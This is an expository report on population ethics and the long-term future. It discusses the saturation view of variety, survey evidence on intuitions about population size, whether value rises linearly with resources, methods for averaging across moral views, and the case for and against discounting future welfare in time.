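The formulas so far don't depend on how similar people's lives are. Similarity could matter a great deal if a future civilisation could copy digital minds. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill argues that nearly all existing theories of value favour a monoculture. In a monoculture, a civilisation finds the mind that produces the most welfare from the available resources and copies it as often as possible.

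The argument compares a world of very different excellent lives with an equally large world of identical copies of the best of those lives. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would improve it. The two worlds would then have the same number of people at every level of welfare, so most theories would rank them equally. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world. MacAskill finds this implausible and concludes that variety has value in itself.

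On the saturation view, an experience adds less value when many similar experiences already exist. The draft illustrates this with a grid of nine squares, each standing for a type of experience. Most experiences contribute to their own square and its neighbours. A square that receives *x* units of welfare is worth *x*/(*x* + 1), so it is never worth more than 1.

Suppose a world contains only one type of experience, which reaches six of the nine squares. With 18 units of welfare, each of the six squares receives 3 and is worth 0.75, so the world is worth 4.5. A million times as much welfare of the same type would raise the world's value only to just under 6. If the welfare came from many different types of experience, the value could approach 9.

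In this example, barely good experiences can reach only the central square, so a world made up entirely of them is worth less than 1, however many there are. This avoids the repugnant conclusion. But the restriction to the central square is an extra assumption, and the draft adopts it partly because it gives this result.

The full theory would need a vastly larger grid. The draft suggests that getting close to the maximum value would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If people in the solar future lived very different lives, its value could keep rising almost in proportion to their number. If they were copies of a few minds, most of the extra lives might add very little. (Whether value also levels off as resources grow is a separate question.)

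The draft treats what it calls "cheap suffering" as the strongest argument against the theory. If bad experiences also add less badness when similar ones exist, then more torture would hardly matter in a universe that already had enough of the same kind. Adding it could even be an improvement if one barely good life came with it. Letting suffering add up without limit would avoid this problem, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia.

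*The Reified Referent*, which gives more weight to suffering than to happiness, raises the further concern that valuing variety could encourage a wider range of good and bad experiences at the expense of stability and tranquillity. This objection is weaker if, as in the draft, only variety among good experiences counts as valuable.

### How do people judge population size?

Philosophers usually test these theories against their own intuitions. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested other people's intuitions in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in total.

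Most participants in one experiment were not neutral about creating happy people. The 369 Americans imagined adding one person to a world and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). An extremely happy person scored 5.64 on average in an empty world and 4.74 in a world of 10 billion people with neutral lives. An extremely unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14, respectively. Participants rated adding a happy person about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad, and cared less about either when many people already existed.

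The economist Dean Spears also found little support for the asymmetry. Nearly 75% of respondents thought that a possible child's happiness and suffering were both relevant to a couple's decision to have the child, and only 15% thought that suffering alone was relevant.

Participants gave suffering more weight than happiness when they judged whole populations. Caviola and colleagues asked 139 people what share of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be a good thing, when happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. The average answer was about 62%, although the most common was 51%. A different group, asked about extreme happiness and suffering, required about 75%. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, notes that these results appear to conflict with the symmetrical ratings for adding one person, and that framing effects are hard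 to avoid in such surveys.

In another experiment, 213 participants compared a population of 1,000 at a happiness of 100 with larger, less happy populations. They tended to favour 100,000 people at 90 over the original 1,000. But they preferred the 1,000 to a billion people at 50, even though the billion had 500,000 times as much total happiness. Participants told to think carefully moved towards the larger population, but on average still slightly preferred the smaller one.

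The experiment most relevant to a vast future asked people to choose between civilisations lasting millions of years. The 402 participants who considered happy civilisations, with no shortage of resources or space, preferred 10,000 inhabitants at a time to 1,000. They also preferred 10 million to 1 million, but less strongly, and slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million.

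Some participants still worried about overcrowding, and they may have assumed that other people existed elsewhere. Even so, the largest civilisation had about the same population as the Earth-bound future, so many people intuitively stop favouring larger populations at sizes far below that of the solar future.

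## Does value keep rising in proportion to resources?

A civilisation with more energy could create more people, make each life longer or richer, or waste the energy. The solar future uses 38 billion times as much energy as the Earth-bound one, and how much better that makes it depends on what people can do with the energy and on how the value of individual lives adds up.

### Energy as the goal

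Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop technology and markets as fast as possible. Some of its writing treats growing energy use as a goal in itself. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, beff, a pseudonymous proponent, argues that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more energy, which helps the new arrangement survive and copy itself. From this, beff concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. According to beff, life, intelligence and capitalism are all products of this tendency, and people should speed it up by spreading beyond the solar system, because most free energy lies outside it, and eventually by moving intelligence out of biological bodies.

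It is unclear whether beff regards energy as the final aim. One passage describes civilisations extracting free energy and "converting it to utility", which makes energy sound like a means. Another refers to "utility/energy", as though the two were the same.

If energy use were the aim, a shell of black dust around the Sun that absorbed all its light and turned it into waste heat would be as good as a flourishing civilisation that used the same power, even though nobody would live there. Wasting energy would also add value, so a digital mind that needed 180,000 watts would be 9,000 times as valuable as one that had the same experiences on 20 watts. A supporter could reply that only energy used by intelligent beings counts, but then something besides energy matters.

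The physics doesn't settle the question either. Even if physical laws make futures with high energy use more likely, that doesn't make those futures good. A reader commenting on beff's notes illustrates this with an imagined doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because it is the "will of the universe" that the patient's nutrients return to the ecosystem.

Beff argues that unconscious machines would not capture all the energy because they would lose out to conscious ones. Beff offers no evidence for this, but if it is true, energy capture would at least be a good sign of conscious life. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that beff has also said a world with less consciousness would have less value, so beff probably values energy at least partly for the minds it supports.

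Bostrom (2003) also considers unused starlight a waste, but only because a civilisation could have used it to create valuable things, such as people with worthwhile lives. On this view, the dust shell is worthless. Cutting a mind's power needs from 180,000 watts to 20 is a large gain, because the same star could then support 9,000 times as many minds.

### One person with a vast amount of energy

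Today, extra resources do little for a person whose basic needs are met. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. In a common model of this, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of welfare. Multiplying someone's resources by 38 billion takes about 35 doublings, so it would add only about 35 times as much welfare as the first doubling.

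Bostrom doubted that this pattern would continue. A civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably use resources to expand people's minds and extend their lives indefinitely. The thousandth extra century of life might not be worth much less than the first. If returns don't fall, people alive today could gain an astronomical amount from space settlement, provided they lived to see it. The size of the universe could then matter greatly even on a person-affecting view.

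However, long lives alone would need little energy. A person using 10,000 watts for a billion years would need about 3 × 10²⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in less than a millionth of a second. All 8 billion people alive today could live that long on less than two hours of the Sun's output. More energy would help them only if it made their minds larger or faster and those improvements kept adding welfare at the same rate, which is much more speculative than a longer life.

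On the total view, value can keep rising in proportion to resources even if each person benefits less and less from having more. A civilisation could give each person the amount of energy that produces the most welfare per watt, and use the rest to create and support more people. Twice the energy would then support twice as many equally good lives.

### Linear views and the best use of resources

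Views about resources differ in how the greatest achievable value grows as a civilisation gains more of them. The formulas below are examples, with *R* as the number of star systems that people use well:

| View | Example | Increase in value from 1 star to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 10²² times |
| Sublinear, with no ceiling | √R | 10¹¹ times |
| Bounded | R / (R + 1) | 2 times |

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely humanity is to achieve most of its potential value if few people deliberately aim for the best outcome. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future worth 0.3 is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5.

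The main test case is a common-sense utopia, in which 100 billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in the solar system, with almost no suffering. If each person used 10,000 watts, together they would need only about half a percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

On a linear view, this utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. If spacecraft could reach only a tenth of light speed, the fraction would still be only one 20-millionth.

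A civilisation would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way. On a linear view, each region adds value independently of the others, so the best future repeats the arrangement that produces the most value per unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this arrangement to be far better than almost anything else people might choose. If it produced 1,000 times as much value per watt as ordinary happy lives, a universe full of such lives would achieve 0.1% of the possible value.

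Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest. They also quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. None of this evidence measures value per unit of energy, and they suspect that Dostoevsky exaggerated.

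Their argument from uncertainty is stronger. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the best use of resources is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary use, and a 90% chance that the two are equally good, they should still expect the best use to be about 100 times as good on average.

Returns could fall in practice even on a linear view. For example, a civilisation might try to maximise its chance of producing infinite value, starting with the most promising methods, so further resources would add less to that chance. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this wouldn't make a great future any easier to reach, because people would still have to pursue something very specific and unusual.

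They also offer a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and fewer than one in 1,000 is worth more than 0.5. These results depend heavily on that independence. If all five factors rose and fell together, perhaps because a wise society gets most things right, about 13% of futures would be worth more than 0.5.

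*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that this model cannot produce a future worse than extinction, although humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat digital minds. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse explains that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because they are unimportant or very unlikely. The omission still limits the model, because an action that makes a great future more likely could also make a terrible one more likely.

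### Where would the ceiling be?

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this hard to accept, which is one reason to think value has a ceiling. The effect of a ceiling depends on whether it applies to the whole universe or only to what humanity adds.

Suppose the value of the whole universe is *x*/(*x* + 10³⁰), where *x* is the number of flourishing galaxies, and 10³⁰ of them already exist beyond our reach. The universe then has half its maximum possible value. If humanity added 20 billion flourishing galaxies, it would still contribute twice as much value as if it added 10 billion, to within one part in 10²⁰. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so this bounded view would have nearly the same practical implications as a linear one. *Non-Additive Axiologies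 in Large Worlds* suggests that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

An infinite universe would create a different problem, because other civilisations might already have reached the ceiling on value. A reader raised this in response to MacAskill's defence of Forethought's saturation view, on which near-copies of an experience add less and less value. If every kind of experience already exists infinitely many times, nothing humanity does could make the universe better. Forethought's original draft suggests either accepting that result for kinds of experience that already exist in infinite numbers, or using a number system that includes infinitesimals, so that another good life still adds an infinitely small amount of value.

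Value can also rise almost in proportion to resources for much of the way to a ceiling, rather than levelling off gradually. With one formula in the draft, it stays proportional to within about one part in 10,000 until it is halfway to the ceiling. Even if value has a ceiling, a great future may still be hard to reach. MacAskill points out that, on the saturation view, a future full of joyful and varied lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if those lives were all broadly human.

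The other option is to cap the value that humanity itself adds, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Under the bounded formula in the table above, one well-used star system is worth 0.5 and 99 together are worth 0.99, so humanity could get most of the possible value from nearby star systems alone.

But this kind of ceiling can favour an option that is worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Option A adds 1 in either case, for a total of 1 or 11. Option B adds 12 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 8 if it is worth 10, for a total of 12 or 2. B's low and high totals are each 1 higher than A's, with the same odds. Yet if the value of humanity's contribution has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1, with the same curve for gains and losses, A scores 0.5 and B averages about 0.02.

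### Counting the good and the bad

A large future would probably contain both happiness and misery, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining them. Separate counting applies the formula R/(R + 1) to the good star systems and to the bad ones, then subtracts the result for the bad systems from the result for the good ones. Joint counting first subtracts the bad systems from the good ones, then applies the formula.

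Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars in the affectable universe and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources, equivalent to one star system, to bad things. On separate counting, the good systems are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad one subtracts 0.5, so the universe is no better than a single utopian star system. A second bad system would reduce the total to 0.33. On joint counting, the universe would still be worth almost exactly 1.

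One part in 10²² is an extremely strict limit. The same fraction of the world's total wealth, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. If even one life in a billion were miserable, a civilisation of this size would contain the equivalent of 10 trillion star systems full of miserable lives.

The limit becomes stricter if badness is unbounded. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this plausible because it seems possible to make any dystopia twice as bad by making it larger. If each bad system subtracted 0.5, with no limit on the total, two of them would cancel out all the good in the universe. Raising the upper bound on goodness would allow more bad systems before they cancelled out the good, but a high enough bound would make the view nearly linear again.

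Joint counting makes it much easier for a future to reach a high value, but it also makes value jump suddenly. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by enough galaxies of happiness. The net total is 0, so this future is no better than extinction. Adding one utopian star system would raise its value to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change could turn a worthless future into a great one.

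Joint counting could also imply that extinction is better than survival if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, because a small chance of an enormous dystopia could outweigh a large chance of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this problem for joint counting, but it applies to separate counting too.

They conclude that a great future is easy to achieve only on a narrow set of views, which combine a low ceiling on humanity's contribution with joint counting. But someone could instead subtract the pains from the pleasures within each life, and then count good and bad lives separately. A future in which everyone sometimes suffered but nobody had a bad life would then lose very little value. This rule makes a great future easier to achieve, but still not easy, because truly miserable lives would remain a serious problem.

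### Averaging the views

People who are unsure whether value has a ceiling could average the views, just as they could average population axiologies. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three views, each given a probability of one third:

| Future | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
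| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is:

$$\frac{0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8}{3} \approx 0.533$$

A 54% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would therefore be very slightly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The exact figure for the linear view hardly matters, because replacing 0.0001 with 0 would still give 0.533.

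The choice of scale matters far more. The table sets the gap between extinction and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, but it doesn't follow from the views that these gaps are equally large. Averaging across the views is like averaging temperatures without knowing which are in Celsius and which in Fahrenheit.

One alternative compares the views in pairs. Bad things count without limit on both the linear view and the ceiling-only view, so the two plausibly agree on how bad the worst feasible future is. Multiplying every figure in the linear column by 10,000 makes them agree. The two views with ceilings plausibly agree about good futures, so their columns can stay as they are. The best feasible future now averages 3,334 and common-sense utopia averages 0.87, so the utopia is about 0.0003 times as valuable as the best feasible future, instead of 0.53 times.

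The change of scale can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we treat the near-best future as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst, the figures above give these results, with the best feasible future set at 1 in each row:

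| Scale | Common-sense utopia | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gap between extinction and best future | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Views compared in pairs | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The ambitious option is far worse than extinction on the first scale, but about ten times as good as the cautious option on the second. A third method gives every view the same spread of values across possible outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that this makes the options almost equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

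Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On the first scale, this discovery should have cut the linear view's influence on familiar choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. The other two methods give the linear view more weight in choices between good futures, so they tentatively conclude that the linear view should matter most in those choices.

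They also acknowledge a way to resist that conclusion. If supporters of the different views could bargain before knowing what the world was like, those who held a linear view would want most of their influence in worlds where people could create even more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. In exchange, they would accept very little influence in our world.

All these methods assume that any two futures can be compared under each view, but the critical-range view described earlier leaves some outcomes unranked. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the assumption very substantive and leave open how much would change without it.

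### What does a low score mean?

A score on this scale only compares a future with the best that humanity could have achieved. A future worth 0.00001 could still be far better than today's world, and all the joy and freedom in it would be real. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against reading a score close to 0 as a judgement that a future is barren.

A reader in the same discussion accepts that the target is narrow but questions whether people should aim at it. If humanity will probably miss, it might do better to seek reliable improvements that are easier to reach. Moorhouse replies that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is only a rule of thumb for finding the action with the highest expected value, which isn't always the right action. He hopes both approaches will usually result in similar actions, such as preventing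 extreme concentrations of power. The reader answers that they could conflict, because the nearest improvement may lead away from the best feasible future.

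## Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

So far, this report has given a good life the same value whether someone lives it this century or in a million years. Pure time preference instead discounts welfare solely because it comes later, at a yearly rate that economists write as δ. If δ is above zero, the happiness of someone living in 1,000 years counts for less than that of an equally happy person today, even if the later person is certain to exist.

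Even low rates have large effects over long periods. If welfare *t* years from now has a weight of $e^{-\delta t}$, one life today counts for as much as the following numbers of later lives:

| δ per year | Lives in 100 years | Lives in 1,000 years | Lives in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 150 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1% | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

These figures assume that the weight falls continuously. At a 1% rate applied in yearly steps, one life today would equal about 21,000 lives in 1,000 years, instead of 22,000.

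### The case for zero

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes the passage, in which Sidgwick allows one exception for our greater uncertainty about how our actions will affect later people and whether they will exist at all. That exception concerns risk, so it does not support a positive δ.

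In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He sets δ at zero for his main results, calls discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", and attributes it to weak imagination. He had sounded more sympathetic to discounting in an earlier talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorses the simple explanation that Ramsey was describing a personal attitude to the distant future in the talk and a standard for governments in the paper, and that the two need not match.

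Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. If someone carelessly shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger, nobody thinks the injury matters less for every extra yard the arrow flew. Parfit saw no reason to treat extra years differently. The philosopher John Broome reaches the same conclusion from impartiality, which rules out favouring one date over another just as it rules out favouring one person over another.

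Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen also imagined a 21-year-old who learns that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an 80-year life today would have been worth about three seconds of life in Cleopatra's time, so the dessert might well have been justified.

Time differs from space in that we can affect the future but not the past, and our choices determine which future people will exist. Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that considerations like these, together with equality and special duties, justify caring less about wellbeing the later it comes.

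Parfit usually replied that such arguments rely on something that often goes along with time, not on time itself. A child conceived next year and a child conceived in 3026 both depend on present choices for their existence, so this dependence can't make the later child matter less. If special duties weaken over the generations, we can account for this directly, without using the date as a stand-in.

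### Does a zero rate demand too much saving?

If later welfare counts as much as present welfare, the present generation should make almost any sacrifice that brings a lasting benefit. Suppose giving up one unit of welfare today would raise welfare by a thousandth of a unit in every later year. The total gain would equal the sacrifice after 1,000 years and would be 1,000 times as large after a million years.

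The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that people have some room to refuse moral demands. He illustrated the point with a saying of Rabbi Hillel, according to Freeman and Groom (2026) in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury. The saying begins "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" and goes on to ask who we are if we are not for others.

The sacrifice could be large. In Ramsey's example, a family with an income of £500 a year should spend about £200 and save £300. Spending £200 a year gives the family 3 units of utility a year, and spending £5,000 would give it 8, the most it could ever have, which Ramsey calls "bliss". Spending one more pound would add a sixtieth of a unit, but saving one pound less would delay bliss by a three-hundredth of a year. A full year's delay loses 5 units (8 minus 3), so this delay loses a sixtieth of a unit, which cancels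 the gain. Ramsey accepted that saving £300 out of £500 was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gets similar results from a very simple economy in which capital always earns the same return, *r*. The best share of output to save is:

$$s = \frac{r-\delta}{\eta r}$$

Here η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a return of 5%, the values that three economists chose for their work on climate change give very different answers:

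| Economist | δ | η | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| William Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

The entry calls the last figure outlandish. But Cline's δ is lower than Stern's and still produces a much lower saving rate, because Cline's η is higher. If η were 3, the saving rate would be only 33% even with a δ of zero.

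A small δ would hardly help either. With Stern's η, raising δ to 0.5% would still leave saving at 90%. Lowering saving to 25% would take a δ of 3.75%, and at that rate one life today would count for as much as 2 × 10¹⁶ lives in 1,000 years. The model exaggerates the problem, though, because it assumes that returns never fall, however much people save.

Discounting can have an unattractive result of its own. In a model where production needs both machinery and a resource that runs out, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal found that with a positive δ, the "best" plan lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run. Robert Solow showed that with no discounting, consumption in such an economy can grow indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from these cases Koopmans's advice to test ethical principles against their consequences in several plausible worlds before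 settling on one. (Tjalling Koopmans was one of the economists who revived Ramsey's problem in the 1960s.)

A limit on what morality demands, like the prerogatives described earlier, would address Arrow's worry without discounting. Freeman and Groom discuss a similar proposal, which keeps δ at zero in the calculation and uses a separate process to protect people alive today from excessive burdens. They doubt governments would run such a process reliably, and suggest a modest δ could serve as a rough safeguard.

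The safeguard also affects choices that require no sacrifice from the present generation. Suppose a government can bury toxic waste at either of two sites, at the same price. Waste at the first site will kill one person in 200 years, and waste at the second will kill five people in 600 years. With a δ of 1%, the five deaths count as less than a tenth as bad as the one, so discounting would favor the second site. Arrow's argument can't justify that choice, because choosing the first site instead would require no sacrifice from anyone alive today.

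Freeman and Groom also raise a more practical problem, which is that a planner with a δ of zero would be indifferent between a hospital today and an identical one in 1,000 years, if nothing else differs. With a δ of 0.5%, a hospital today would be worth about as much as two in 140 years. Most people would surely build the hospital now, but that may be because they doubt that a hospital promised for the year 3026 would be built. The example assumes there is no such risk, but it is hard to ignore.

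### May people favour nearer generations?

If parents may put their own children first, perhaps the present generation may likewise favour itself, its children and its grandchildren over people in the distant future. *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (Mogensen 2022) calls this discounting for kinship. The title comes from Stern, who thought this was the only ethical argument with any force for a positive rate.

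Parfit had two objections to discounting future people's welfare because our ties to them are weaker. First, a government may spend more on helping its own citizens than on helping foreigners, but that doesn't entitle it to ignore foreigners who would die from the fallout of its nuclear tests. Partiality might therefore excuse us for not improving distant lives, but not for poisoning them. Second, he thought the discount should stop growing at some point, because we owe some concern even to complete strangers, and our remote descendants should matter to us at least that much.

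Mogensen defends discounting for kinship against these objections, but finds other apparent limits to it. One is that people who live sooner are often not closer kin. For example, someone who cares more about their future grandchildren than about strangers alive today favours people who come later. This is less of a problem when the whole world makes the decision, because everyone alive now is then part of the group deciding. Mogensen concludes that the limits largely disappear for global decisions, such as those about climate change.

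Even then, the discount need not be exponential. The present generation may have closer ties to people born in 50 years than to people born in 500, but it is hard to see how its ties to people in 10,000 years could be much stronger than its ties to people in 20,000. One could go further and hold that distance in time weakens our duties by itself, without any appeal to kinship. That view also seems plausible only if the weight on later welfare levels off above zero. Suppose, for example, that the weight is:

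$$0.1 + 0.9e^{-0.01t}$$

This weight falls almost as fast as it would under a δ of 1% for the first few decades. But it never drops below 0.1, so one life today never counts for more than ten later lives.

Ramsey noticed that if the discount rate changes with distance in time, as it does here, different generations can disagree about what to do. Suppose people today must choose whether to save 10 lives in 1,000 years or 11 lives in 1,100 years. Under the formula above, lives at both dates have a weight of almost exactly 0.1, so they choose to save the 11. For people living in 1,000 years, each of the 10 lives has a weight of 1 and each of the 11 has a weight of only 0.43, so they would save the 10. Exponential discounting avoids this problem because the ratio between the two weights is the same whenever the choice is made.

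The conflict is a serious problem if δ is meant to be part of a standard that every generation can share. It is much less surprising if δ represents partiality, because two parents can each favour their own child without either making a mistake, and two generations can likewise each favour their own members.

Partiality may also affect only what people ought to do, not how good the future would be. A father may save his daughter rather than two strangers without believing that her survival is the better outcome. Anyone who uses a discounted sum to measure the future's value therefore needs a reason other than partiality to discount.

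### Should governments follow people's preferences?

Another argument for a positive rate appeals to democracy. People are often impatient, and cost-benefit analysis usually takes their preferences as given, so an official who sets δ at zero could seem to be overruling the public on philosophical grounds. Freeman and Groom quote a similar complaint made by two economists in 1995, about officials who insist on a constant discount rate when experiments show that people don't use one.

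However, most of those experiments are about private choices, such as whether to take a small payment now or a larger one in a few months, and they can produce yearly discount rates of around 30%. Applied to society, a 30% rate would make one life today worth about 2,600 lives in 30 years, which hardly anyone would defend. People may also answer differently as citizens than as consumers. In the surveys that Freeman and Groom review, respondents who choose between public benefits for different generations usually give rates near 1% or below, though one study from 2026 found about 4%.

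Some private impatience also comes from expecting to die. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same constant population and the same welfare per person every year. In one, everyone dies at 65 and is replaced by a newborn, while in the other this happens at 70. A discount rate based on each person's chance of survival would give later welfare less weight in the first society, even though the same number of people would be alive to enjoy it in both.

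Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) accepts that preferences matter within a single life. If someone wants their basketball team to win in 2022 rather than 2030, a theory that values satisfying preferences should respect that, however irrational it seems. But trade-offs between generations involve different people, and one person's impatience is no reason to give someone else less. Future people also can't vote, so a democratic decision about δ leaves out most of the people it affects.

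Even if governments did follow preferences, market behaviour would be a poor guide to them. Freeman and Groom describe a model by the economist Frikk Nesje in which people care about everyone's descendants, not only their own. When a family saves for its children, other people who care about those children benefit too, but the family ignores this when it decides how much to save. Total saving therefore understates how much people care about the future. In Nesje's illustration, if that concern is 10–20% stronger than saving levels indicate, the right discount rate is 20–40% lower.

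### Can an endless future be valued without discounting?

Adding up welfare without a discount works for any future that ends. If the future never ends, the total can be infinite. Suppose every generation has a welfare of 1 in one world and 2 in another. Both totals are infinite, so we can't use the totals to show that the second world is better.

There may also be no best plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, attributed to the mathematician David Gale, in which infinitely many generations must share a cake that neither grows nor spoils. Each extra bite adds less welfare than the one before, so moving some cake from a generation with more to one with less always improves the outcome. Only equal shares can't be improved this way, but an equal share among infinitely many generations is nothing, which is the worst possible outcome.

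Ramsey added up how far each generation falls short of bliss. If the shortfalls shrink quickly enough, their total is finite even though total welfare isn't, and the best plan is the one with the smallest total shortfall. The method fails when people can't get close enough to bliss fast enough, as in the cake problem.

Economists later proved that the difficulty runs deeper. Koopmans and Peter Diamond asked for a formula that would give every endless series of generations a score, with three properties:

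- Very similar series get similar scores.
- Making one generation better off, and none worse off, raises the score.
- Swapping the welfare of two generations leaves the score unchanged.

No formula can have all three properties, so one that keeps the first two must treat generations unequally. For example, suppose the first generation has a welfare of 1 and every other generation has 0. By the third property, the score stays the same if the 1 belongs to the tenth generation instead, or the millionth. But the later the 1 comes, the longer the series matches one of all zeros. If two series count as similar when they match for a very long time, the first property requires the scores to approach the score for all zeros. They can't, because the second property requires a series with a 1 to score higher than all zeros, and the third keeps that gap the same however late the 1 comes.

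Diamond's result also holds for a stricter definition of similarity, on which two series are similar only if they are close at every date. So the result doesn't depend on treating distant differences as unimportant, as the first definition arguably does. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra later showed that no formula can satisfy the other two properties even if the first is dropped.

We can still compare some series fairly, even though these results rule out giving every series a score. Under the overtaking criterion, one series is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total of welfare is never lower. For example, 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on is better than 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on because its running total is always higher by 1.

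Some pairs never settle. Suppose series A is 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and series B is 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Running total of B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The lead changes with every generation, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no formula can assign scores that match the criterion's rankings, even for the pairs it does rank. Anyone who uses the criterion therefore cannot express the value of an endless future as a single number.

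A positive δ makes the totals finite, provided welfare doesn't grow too fast, but the mathematics doesn't determine how high δ should be. If δ were 0.0001% a year, constant welfare lasting forever would be worth the same as a million undiscounted years of it, and the value of anything in the next few thousand years would barely change. A weight that levels off above zero, like the one suggested for partiality, would still leave the total infinite.

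The problem may not arise in practice. The Earth-bound and solar futures both end after a million years, and even the affectable universe contains a limited amount of energy. Expected totals also stay finite without any pure time preference if welfare per century has an upper limit and the risk of extinction never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if there is even a small chance that good lives will continue for ever, the undiscounted expected value is infinite.

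### What do experts recommend?

Because the arguments conflict, governments have often turned to expert opinion. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts on discounting, most of them economists. The average recommendation for δ was 1.1% a year, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. Freeman and Groom report that 38% of the answers were between 0 and 0.1%.

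In a 2023 survey, Nesje and colleagues asked philosophers at what annual rate welfare should be discounted just because it comes later. The median answer was zero, but the average was 0.9%, not far below the economists' average of 1.1%. If at least half of the philosophers said zero and none chose a negative rate, the rest must have averaged 1.8% or more, so philosophers seem to be more divided than their median suggests.

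Freeman and Groom ran another survey in early 2026 for their UK review, and 68 people recommended a value for δ. The median was 0.5% both overall and among UK academics and government staff, but 0.1% among nine people whom Freeman and Groom had picked out as experts. The sample was small, and anyone could take part. Respondents also read in the introduction that the government's current figure was 0.5%, which may have drawn some answers towards it.

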